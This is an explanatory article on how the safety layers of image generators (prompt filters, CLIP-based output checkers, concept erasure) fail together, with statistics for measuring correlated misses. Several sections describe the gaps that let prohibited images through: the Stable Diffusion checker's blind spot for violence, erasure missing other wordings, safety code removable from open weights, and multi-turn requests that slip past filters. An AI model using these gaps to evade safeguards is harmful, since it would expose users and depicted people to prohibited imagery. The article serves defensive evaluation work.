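# Correlated failures across the safety layers of image generation pipelines

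## The safety layers of an image generator, from prompt to picture

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most people use one inside a product, and the company behind the product adds safety layers meant to keep it from delivering sexual images, gore, fake photographs of real people and anything else the company's rules prohibit. The model and these layers form a pipeline that runs from the user's prompt to the delivered image. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image products generate 4 billion pictures a week, so even a rare failure happens often.

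Companies publish little about how their pipelines work. Outsiders know the most about the pipeline of Stable Diffusion, a model that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Most research on attacking and defending image generators uses this model, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

### One request, stage by stage

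Suppose a user types "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse".

The prompt filter, if the operator has installed one, comes first. It can refuse a request before any image is generated. Refusing at this stage takes little computation, but the decision is based only on the prompt's text.

The text then goes to the text encoder, a network that converts each word or word fragment into a vector (a list of numbers). The generator receives the request only as these vectors, so anyone who alters the encoder also alters what the generator draws.

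The model then generates the picture. Stable Diffusion is based on the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The model works on a latent, a small, compressed grid of numbers that represents a picture without its imperceptible detail. It starts from random noise. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current latent is noise, and the program subtracts some of it. Diffusion models of that period needed between 25 and 1,000 steps per picture. The encoded text enters at each step through cross-attention. Each location in the unfinished picture produces a query, each word vector produces a key and a value, and the location takes the most from the words whose keys best match its query.

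The network in fact makes two noise estimates per step, one with the text and one without. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule for combining them, which goes by the name of classifier-free guidance:

guided estimate = ε(no text) + α × [ε(text) − ε(no text)], with α greater than 1

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and α amplifies that shift. A safety layer can also act here by adding its own shift.

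When the loop ends, an image decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder takes no text input, and none of the erasure methods that Kim and Qi catalogue modifies it. The output classifier comes last, and it can withhold the finished image. In Stable Diffusion, the classifier receives the image but not the prompt.

### Filters on the prompt

The simplest prompt filter checks each word of the prompt against a list of prohibited terms. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses anything that isn't on the list.

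A text classifier replaces the list with a network trained on labelled examples. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how such filters treat different English dialects, includes two of these classifiers. An open-source one, built on the small language network DistilBERT, scores each prompt and flags it at a threshold of 0.5. The other, OpenAI's moderation service, returns a separate score for each category of harm. The audit also covers Latent Guard, which works on the encoded prompt instead of the raw text. It was trained to map text vectors into a space designed for safety checks, where it measures how close a prompt lies to the stored vectors of listed harmful concepts.

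*InGuard* (2026) filters encoded text using the output of the generator's own text encoder. It averages the prompt's word vectors and passes the result to a small network that scores it separately for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. A high score for pornography or gore can block a request, but a high score for intellectual property alone cannot. This design avoids encoding the prompt a second time, but it makes the filter depend on the same text encoder as the generator.

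The newest kind of filter is a general language model acting as judge. The operator gives it the prompt and a written policy and asks whether the prompt violates the policy. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, attributes the move towards language models in content filtering to the weaknesses of conventional classifiers, which depend heavily on their training data, generalise poorly to new kinds of risky content and adapt badly when the policy changes. A language model needs no retraining, but its judgments are then only as good as the policy text.

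The offensiveness of a prompt is evidently a poor guide to whether the picture will be unsafe, which is a good reason to check the picture as well as the text. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each one for nudity, violence or horror. They also scored the prompts from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automatic rater of toxic language. Their 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan all scored above 0.8, but only 23% of the resulting pictures were unsafe, probably because many of the prompts were opinions with little in them to draw. A set of 30 template prompts, most of which scored below 0.5, produced unsafe pictures 76% of the time. A filter built for image prompts ought to predict unsafe pictures better than Perspective,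 which rates offensive language.

### CLIP and the check on the finished picture

The best-known output classifier rests on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns texts into vectors and the other turns images into vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet together with their accompanying text. Given a batch of N matching pairs, there are N² ways to combine an image with a text. Training raises the similarity of the N true combinations and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

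cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, CLIP encodes a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" as vectors that lie close together. It can therefore check an image against almost anything a person can describe by encoding the description and the image and measuring the angle between the two vectors.

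Stable Diffusion's safety checker does exactly this. It came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the source code. The checker runs the finished image through CLIP's image network and compares the resulting vector with 17 stored vectors, each of them the encoding of a short text that names an unwanted concept. Every concept has its own threshold. The code, which Hugging Face maintains as part of its widely used diffusers library, computes for each concept i

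score(i) = cos(image, concept i) − threshold(i) + a

and flags the image if any score is above zero. The term a is normally zero. Three further vectors stand for "special care" concepts, and if the image matches one of those, a becomes 0.01, which in effect lowers all 17 thresholds by that amount. A special-care match blocks nothing by itself. The user gets a black rectangle in place of a flagged image.

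The developers set the thresholds by hand. They published the concepts only as vectors to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a copy of the model card hosted by DeepInfra. Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered it by encoding a long list of candidate words and looking for matches, recovering 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern nudity and sex, and the three special-care concepts are depictions of children. The filter has no stored vectors for violence or gore, so even the most graphic images of them pass, and adjusting the thresholds would not change this. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a text-based replacement for the checker, describes the same gap.

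The checker also blocks images it should allow. When Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man". Fifteen is a small sample, but the difference is consistent with how the method works. The angle between two vectors reflects the associations CLIP learned from the web, including ones unrelated to the policy.

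Other output classifiers avoid some of this. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. The multi-headed classifier that *DiffGuard* describes has separate outputs for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. A visual question-answering model takes the image and a question about its content. Chen and colleagues compared several such tools against their human labels and chose question answering for its accuracy. They found plain CLIP similarity not accurate enough.

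### Changing what the model can draw

Concept erasure changes an existing model so that it no longer generates a chosen kind of content. Developers can attempt something similar before training by removing unsafe pictures from the data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But that requires training the model again, and the mistakes of the classifier that sorted the pictures carry over to the new model. There are four main methods of concept erasure.

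Engineers can fine-tune the generator, which means training it a little further. They pick a harmless substitute for the unwanted concept and adjust the network until its noise estimate for the concept matches the original network's estimate for the substitute. In Kim and Qi's notation, slightly simplified, training minimises

‖ε_new(z, c_erase) − ε_old(z, c_target)‖²

where z is a noisy latent and the two c's are the encoded texts. Their example maps "Van Gogh" to "artist", after which a request for a Van Gogh yields some unspecific painting.

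Closed-form editing aims at the same substitution by algebra. The cross-attention layers multiply each word vector by matrices to obtain its key and value. An editor looks for a new matrix W that minimises

‖W c_erase − W_old c_target‖²

usually with extra terms that hold other concepts in place. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training loop. One such method, UCE, can map "nudity" to an empty string.

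The third route is to retrain the text encoder so that it gives a prohibited phrase roughly the same vectors as a harmless one, and the generator never receives the request in its original form. The retrained encoder also works with other generators built on the same version of CLIP. The main drawback, according to Kim and Qi, is that retraining requires a large, carefully prepared set of safe and unsafe examples.

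Steering leaves all the model's weights (its learned numbers) unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, the standard example, adds a term to the guidance formula that pushes each noise estimate away from unsafe content, with a strength the operator can set. PromptGuard, which *Not Safe for All* also tested, attaches a set of optimised vectors to the encoded prompt. Chen and colleagues classify steering as "post-hoc correction", along with the black-rectangle checker, which is a little confusing because steering acts while the picture is still forming.

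Erasure is seldom complete. Zhang and colleagues report that methods of this kind work reasonably well when a prompt names the prohibited thing and less well when it does not. This is roughly what one would expect from the formulas, since the substitution covers the encoded phrases that the engineers chose, and other wordings have other vectors. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause. Most methods train on noisy latents that the edited model would not itself produce, so when the edited model generates a picture, it passes through states on which it was never corrected. The paper's remedy is to let the edited model generate and to correct it on the states it reaches. Chen and colleagues found that stronger erasure often lowers the quality of unrelated images, which gives an operator a reason to use weaker erasure.

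### What remains when the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own machine with their own code. Prompt filters, output classifiers and steering are all in the code around the weights, and as Zheng and colleagues stress, a user can leave them out. According to the Stable Diffusion model card, the model is intended to be used with the safety checker, but nothing in the weights enforces this. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the library's pipeline for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, does not include the checker in the first place.

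When users control the code, only changes inside the model survive, and some are easier to undo than others. A retrained text encoder is probably the easiest, because OpenAI published the original CLIP weights and a user could put the old encoder back. Edits to the generator are harder to undo, though further training can in principle restore what they removed. Zheng and colleagues exclude such training from the threats their method is meant to withstand. All the safety layers are present only where somebody hosts the model and controls the code.

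### What chat products add

Hosted image generation now happens largely in chat, where the user's own words may never reach the image model. OpenAI's chat model automatically revises the prompt before generation, and developers receive the revised text in a separate field. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same step for OpenAI image models on Azure. This rewriting can be extensive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that searches the web and reasons about a basic prompt before drawing. Such a pipeline contains at least two prompts, the user's and the revised one, and a filter on each is a separate safety layer. The revision may tone a request down or add detail that the user left out.

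When an image generator remembers the conversation, a user's request can be spread over several messages. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers describes editing over several turns, with earlier images kept in context. The third-party *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* warns that previous pictures in a chat may affect later ones even after the user changes the prompt. A message like "Same again, but at night" makes no sense without the previous turn, so a filter that receives only the latest message checks only part of the request.

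When a user edits an image, the input includes an uploaded photograph as well as a written instruction. Each may be harmless on its own, but together they may produce a fake nude of a real person. Checking only the text or only the photograph cannot detect this, so OpenAI's safety layers include a combined analysis of both, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

Each of these layers misses some harmful cases. Suppose that a prompt filter misses 10 of 100 prohibited requests, and that an output classifier, given the pictures from all 100, also misses 10. If the two layers miss entirely different requests, together they stop all 100. If they miss the same 10, those 10 pictures reach the user, and the classifier stops only what the filter had already stopped. Each layer has the same miss rate in both situations, so testing the layers one at a time cannot show whether they miss the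 same cases.

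## What independent failure means and how to measure it

Statistical independence lies between those two extremes. Two layers fail independently if knowing that one missed a request doesn't help predict whether the other missed it too. In the example, the classifier would miss a tenth of the filter's 10 misses, just as it misses a tenth of everything else, so on average one picture in 100 would get past both layers by chance and reach the user.

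### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking safety layers assumes that they fail independently. If n independent layers each miss a share p of the harmful cases, the joint miss rate (the share that every layer misses) is pⁿ. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a study of computer security, starts from this formula. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the joint failure rate is 10%, and the single safeguard is the better choice.

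People often picture layered defence as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image Dung and Mai credit to the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a layer, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. The picture doesn't show how often that happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. Those three work by quite different physical means, so there is some reason to expect them to fail under different conditions. Only measurement can show whether AI safeguards do too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

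### The exact joint miss rate of two layers

The simple product is a special case of a formula that always holds. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of harmful cases, and let phi be the correlation between their misses. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros, where a one marks a miss. It is 0 when the misses are independent. The formula only rearranges the definition of phi, so it needs no assumption about how the layers work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses it to study the defences around language models.

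Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests and an output classifier misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If they have a phi of 0.3, it is 0.02 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 5.6%. This correlation nearly triples the joint miss rate because the rate under independence is so small. The difference matters more when people can retry. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, someone who makes 20 attempts gets at least one prohibited image 33% of the time at a joint miss rate of 2%, and 68% of the time at 5.6%.

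The worst case is complete overlap, where the filter also misses everything that the classifier misses. The joint miss rate is then 10%. Phi is still not 1, because the two columns would have to be identical for that, and the filter's column has twice as many ones. When p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

maximum phi = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

which is about 0.67 here. A phi of 0.3 is therefore 45% of the maximum for this pair, and it could be a much larger or smaller part of the maximum for another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of the checks on actions that AI agents propose, gives both the raw phi and its ratio to the maximum for this reason.

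Correlated layers can still be worth having. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter in the example misses 200. At a phi of 0.3, the classifier catches 144 of those, or 72%, while an independent classifier would catch 90%. Even at complete overlap, it catches 100 of the 200. The filter becomes useless at that point, because the classifier alone would have let through the same 100 requests.

Correlation has the opposite effect on legitimate users. It reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, because a false alarm from any one layer is enough to block a request. If the filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless requests and the classifier 5%, independent layers together block 8.8%, while layers whose false alarms overlap completely block only 5%. An operator who chooses layers that miss different harmful requests may also get layers that wrongly block different harmless ones.

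### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The score is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as much as the real stack does. In the example, g is about 14.1%, and the two layers would score exactly 2 if they were independent. At a phi of 0.3, they score ln(0.056) / ln(0.141), or about 1.47.

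Complete overlap gives a score of about 1.18 rather than 1, because the classifier is better than the average of the two layers. This floor rises as the layers' miss rates move apart, so a score is hard to interpret without it. The score of 1.47 is 36% of the way from the floor to full independence.

| Phi | Joint misses per 1,000 harmful requests | Share of the filter's misses that the classifier catches | Equivalent layers |
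|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 84% | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 72% | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60% | 1.29 |
| 0.67 (maximum) | 100 | 50% | 1.18 |

The score measures how much the layers' misses overlap, so it is a poor measure of protection. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases score a perfect 2 but let through 25% of those cases. Two layers that both miss the same 1% let through only that 1%, yet they score 1. Yang makes the same point and warns against treating a high score as proof that a stack is good enough.

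### Hard cases make separate layers fail together

Two layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers have no connection to each other. Suppose that half of the harmful requests are easy to recognise and half are hard. The filter misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the classifier misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are again 20% and 10%. If the misses are independent within each half, the layers jointly miss 0.1% of the easy requests and 6.3% of the hard ones, which averages to 3.2%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only 2%. Phi is 0.1, entirely because the same requests are hard for both layers.

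Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been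 tested on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on about 127. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

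Some of the shared faults were errors in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. Education at the same university doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. One of several hypotheses they offered was that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error.

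Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails to work. When supporters of the method objected, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the experiment had examined one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. The researcher Les Hatton later found dependent failures on a different problem. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), he also showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one without being independent.

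Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had meanwhile worked out why separate development is not enough. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Pick two of these programs at random. The probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

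joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate that multiplication predicts, and the variance adds to it. The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard, so two programs written independently will almost inevitably fail together more often than chance. For example, if θ is 5% on the easy half of the inputs and 35% on the hard half, the average failure rate is 20% and the variance is 0.0225. The joint failure rate is then 6.25%, compared with the 4% that multiplication predicts.

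This model draws both programs from the same population, which suits two similar classifiers better than a text filter and an image classifier. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller generalised it to versions built by different methods, each with its own pattern of easy and hard inputs. The covariance of the two patterns then replaces the variance in the formula. For the filter and classifier above, the covariance is 0.012, the difference between 3.2% and 2%.

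The covariance can also be negative, in which case both layers miss the same request less often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose that the classifier missed 18% of the requests that the filter finds easy and only 2% of those that the filter finds hard. Its overall miss rate would still be 10%, but the joint miss rate would fall to 0.8%. An operator who checks the prompt first and the image afterwards is hoping for something like this. A prompt with innocent wording can produce an obviously prohibited image, so a case that is hard for the filter may be easy for the classifier, though how often that happens has to be measured.

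The cause of a correlation makes no difference to the number of prohibited pictures that get out, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to fix the pipeline. If two layers fail together because they share a faulty component, replacing the component in one of them should help. If the content is hard for every available method, a different layer of about the same quality probably won't help much. Alotaibi and Ahmed try to separate the two with a statistical model:

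log-odds that an attempt succeeds = α(layer) + u(request)

Each layer has its own level of permissiveness α, and each request has a difficulty u that is the same for all layers. The model shows how much correlation would arise from difficulty alone, and any correlation above that needs another explanation. Yang instead measures a case's difficulty by the share of layers that miss it, excluding the pair under study. Neither method cleanly separates difficulty from other causes. Yang's estimate of the part due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers supplied the score and what counted as a miss. The score also has a problem in principle, because any weakness those layers share with the pair will look like difficulty.

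Phi also depends on the mix of test cases, so a value measured on one mix may not hold for another. An attacker who learns to send only the hard requests from the example gets 6.3% of them through, about twice the earlier rate. But phi on those requests is 0, because the two layers are independent within the hard half. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, which an attacker can change.

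### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Reports that two safeguards "fail together" can refer to quite different experiments. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities and acknowledge that an earlier version of their work confused two of them.

Two layers are co-vulnerable at the behaviour level when the same kind of prohibited content can get past each of them. To measure this, an evaluator attacks the prompt filter and the output classifier separately, usually with different prompts, lists the kinds of content that get past each, and compares the lists. If graphic violence is on both lists, an attacker can get it past either layer, but there may be no single prompt that gets it past both.

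To measure prompt-level co-failure, the evaluator gives each prompt to the filter, generates the image even if the filter blocks the prompt, and gives the image to the classifier. This produces two verdicts on the same request, which the evaluator uses in the formula for the joint miss rate.

The figure that matters to the company and the public is the assembled-stack residual, which is what gets through when all the layers run in their real order and the attacker targets the whole pipeline.

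Two layers can fail on exactly the same subjects even though no single prompt defeats both. For example, the classifier may recognise every picture produced by prompts that get past the word list. Conversely, two layers may miss the same ordinary prompts even though attacks designed for each layer succeed on different subjects.

Testing the layers on shared inputs isn't enough to predict how the assembled pipeline will behave either, because layers change what later layers receive. Suppose an evaluator tests the classifier on pictures from the original model, and the operator then adds concept erasure. The edited model may produce fewer prohibited pictures, but those that remain may be less explicit and harder to classify. Rewriting prompts in a chat product can have a similar effect. Separate tests can make the pipeline look either safer or less safe than it is. A successful input must get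 past every layer at once, which may leave an attacker with very few options, but an attacker who searches against the complete pipeline may find inputs that no separate test included. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the estimate combined from separate tests was too optimistic in every case where the data were sufficient to determine the direction of the error.

### The undefended rate and the pass-through layer

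Some prohibited prompts produce harmless or meaningless pictures even with the safety layers off, so an attack's success rate should be compared with a baseline measured without the layers. If 1,000 prohibited prompts yield 600 prohibited pictures with the layers off and 550 with one layer on, that layer stopped 50 of 600 pictures. Counting all 450 unsuccessful prompts as stopped by the layer would include 400 that produced no prohibited picture even without it.

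The same baseline also reveals layers that do nothing. Suppose two layers block none of these prompts and change none of the pictures. If the evaluator counts an attack as successful whenever a prohibited picture comes out, both layers fail on the same 600 prompts and appear to succeed on the same 400. Phi is 1 because each layer passes along what the model would have produced without it, though the result could be mistaken for a perfect shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed call such layers pass-through members of the stack, and found several in theirs. They detect them by calculating phi between each layer's results and the undefended results on the same prompts. A value near 1 means that the layer changes almost none of the outcomes.

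The number of prompts a layer blocks can't replace this check. A filter might block 300 of the 400 prompts that were never going to produce a prohibited picture. Its block rate across all prompts would be 30%, but it would have prevented nothing. A layer that is useful in general may also do little against a particular kind of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for a chatbot that reads documents. The input filter never receives the documents, so adding it reduces the success rate of instructions hidden in them only from 80% to 76%.

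### Repeated runs and the size of the test

The results of an image test vary by chance for several reasons. The starting noise changes with each run, so the same prompt can produce a prohibited image once and a harmless one the next time. Automated attacks often use random search. The people or models that judge the results are not perfectly consistent. When the same judge scores every layer, its mistakes can also make the layers look more alike than they are.

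Alotaibi and Ahmed deal with this by running the same attack several times on the undefended model and calculating phi between the runs. The result is usually well above zero, because an attack tends to succeed on the same easy content each time. The phi between two separately attacked layers must exceed this baseline before it is evidence of a shared weakness. For example, if phi is 0.6 between two undefended runs, a phi of 0.6 between two layers is no reason to suspect one. One pair of runs is not enough to set the baseline. In their study, adding a third run changed it noticeably and overturned the conclusion for one of the two models they tested.

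Tests also need to be large. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, 100 harmful prompts should produce on average two joint misses if the layers are independent and between five and six if phi is 0.3. But by chance, independent layers would produce four or more about one time in seven, and the correlated layers would produce three or fewer nearly one time in five, so a single test of that size often can't distinguish the two cases.

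Correlation between failures is harder to measure when the layers rarely fail. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful cases, independence predicts one joint miss in 10,000. A phi of 0.1 raises that to about 11, but a test with 300 prompts would probably find none in either situation. If a layer misses nothing in the test, phi is undefined because that layer's results don't vary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it without an experiment.

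## Components and definitions that the layers share

When joint failures are too rare to count, the design of a pipeline is the next best evidence. Someone who knows which networks, word lists, training labels and policies go into each layer can identify possible common causes, meaning single facts about the design that could make several layers fail together. Inspecting the design can't show how often layers fail together, because layers that share a network may still miss different requests, and layers with no parts in common may both miss the hard ones. To find out whether a shared part matters, an engineer would have to replace it in one layer, repeat the test on the same requests and see whether phi falls.

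Published designs suggest five things that safety layers may share. Several layers may use CLIP networks, define prohibited concepts with short texts, learn from the same data, or apply the same written policy. A single moderation model may also check both the prompt and the picture.

### CLIP before and after the generator

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP in both its text encoder and its safety checker. If an operator adds a filter on the encoded prompt, as InGuard does, that third layer also depends on CLIP.

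The text network and the image network have separate weights, so they overlap less than their common name suggests. They share a training set of captioned web images and the space in which both place their vectors. A misleading text vector does not directly affect the checker, which receives only the picture. The more likely danger is an association that both networks learned from the captions. If people on the web rarely label some kind of content plainly, neither the words for it nor the pictures of it will have vectors close to that of the plain name the engineers stored.

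Safety classifiers that different teams build on CLIP can share a weakness. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier for "racy" pictures, a category that covers nudity and sexual content. It combined CLIP's image network with a small second network that produced a safety score. OpenAI found that pictures with only a small offensive area were a problem for this classifier. A year earlier, Rando and colleagues had described much the same weakness in Stable Diffusion's checker, which was also built on CLIP.

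OpenAI then tested its classifier on 64 difficult images, many of them with small offensive regions. The first version caught one. The company tuned the training settings, cleaned the labels and added training pictures in which a prohibited image covered a fifth of a harmless one. It also ran the classifier on three crops of each picture instead of one. The final version caught 50 of the 64. False alarms on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, so the classifier had not simply become stricter. CLIP's weights stayed frozen throughout, so most of the blind spot that the two classifiers shared evidently came from how people had trained and used the parts around CLIP.

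CLIP can also affect the evaluation. Researchers often use the Q16 classifier to decide whether a generated picture is unsafe, and Q16 uses CLIP. If a study tests a CLIP-based output classifier with a CLIP-based judge, both will miss some of the same unsafe pictures. The study will count those pictures as safe and underestimate the joint miss rate.

### Prohibited concepts defined by words

Each layer needs a definition of what to stop, and the easiest kind to write is a word or phrase. Stable Diffusion's checker, Latent Guard and erasure methods such as UCE all start from definitions of this kind. If engineers take them all from one list, no layer will have a definition for a topic the list omits.

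Something similar can happen with public tools even without a common list. The checker has no concept for violence, and *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the erasure methods ESD and SafeGen target only pornographic content. A pipeline that combines ESD with the checker has two layers against nudity, but on violent prompts their joint miss rate would be close to 100%, even though they have no component in common.

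How much depends on the choice of words is something that Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured directly. They took seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. A language model wrote 30 terms for each, and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned them into vectors. The vectors for a list of terms define a subspace, a set of directions in which those terms mainly vary. Some safeguards remove from a prompt whatever lies in such a subspace. For two subspaces with k directions each, the paper computes

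overlap(U, V) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the columns of U and V are the directions. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

Two lists of five different terms for the same category produced subspaces with an average overlap of only 0.34. With ten terms in each list, the overlap was 0.56. Harmless categories gave slightly higher values, 0.37 and 0.62, so the unsafe categories are not especially coherent. This is bad for an individual layer because its coverage depends on which examples someone happened to think of. It helps a stack, because two teams that write their own lists for "violence" will probably leave different gaps. Layers that use the same list lose this advantage because they have the same gaps.

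In this encoder, different unsafe categories, such as hate and violence, overlapped by 0.028 on average. That is close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories, such as food and animals, and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six unsafe categories, it covered the seventh much less well than the original six, and adding directions did not close the gap. Two layers that both depend on a general "unsafe" direction are therefore likely to be weak on the same omitted category.

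In the same study, a simple classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones detected 94.5% of the unsafe terms it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms but 27% of allowed terms from areas such as medicine, combat sports, film stunts and military history. Layers that use these vectors probably raise false alarms on many of the same requests. An operator who responds by relaxing every layer for medical pictures would leave the same gap in all of them.

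### Training data and labels

A layer can also inherit another layer's mistakes through its training labels. For the first version of the DALL·E 3 classifier, OpenAI ran its text moderation service on users' prompts and gave each picture the label of the prompt that produced it. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the prompt filter. If a prompt gets past the filter and yields an explicit picture, the picture enters the training set as "safe", and the classifier learns to pass others like it.

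OpenAI reports the opposite error, in which flagged prompts sometimes produced harmless pictures. The company relabelled the data with a Microsoft service that scores the picture itself, and people checked 1,024 images to find a suitable threshold. With the new labels, the classifier caught 24 of the 64 difficult images instead of 7, and false alarms on the separate test fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. This comes close to the experiment of replacing a shared part, but OpenAI published only the classifier's own accuracy, which doesn't show whether its misses overlapped less with the prompt filter's.

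Bias in the data can also affect several stages. Images of women made up a disproportionate share of those that filters removed from DALL·E's training data as sexual. OpenAI attributes this partly to the image data and possibly to bias the filtering classifier had learned. OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and relied more on specific ones for graphic sexual and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data but left more for later layers to block. An output classifier trained on similar data may have similar biases.

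Buying layers from different companies may not prevent correlated failures. Mistral, a French AI company, notes that visual safety data is scarce because language models can generate unsafe text for training but not unsafe images. It supplements the limited moderation datasets with general-purpose pictures as harmless examples. If few collections of unsafe images exist, classifiers from separate vendors have probably learned from some of the same ones.

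Training data filtering and later fine-tuning can also target the same content. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the Flux models, works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material from its training data. It then fine-tunes the models in several rounds to suppress such material and intimate images made without consent. Fine-tuning can catch some of what filtering misses because it acts on what the model generates rather than on a list of known files. Neither step gives reason to expect protection against other kinds of content.

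### One policy and one moderation model

The DALL·E 3 pipeline had fairly varied parts. ChatGPT could refuse a request, a text classifier and word lists checked the prompt, ChatGPT rewrote it, and the CLIP-based classifier checked the picture. The pipeline for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI described in September 2026, is more uniform. Language models first check the request against the company's policy. A "safety reasoning model" that accepts text and images then checks everything that goes into the image generator, and the same model checks the finished picture.

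A common policy is hard to avoid, since a company presumably wants all its layers to enforce the same rules, but an omission or a vague sentence in it affects every layer. Omissions also complicate measurement, because an evaluator who judges images by the policy will count no miss, while an outsider may count a miss by every layer. OpenAI reports that it has shifted its evaluations from matching categories towards judging the harm in actual outputs, which should expose some of these omissions.

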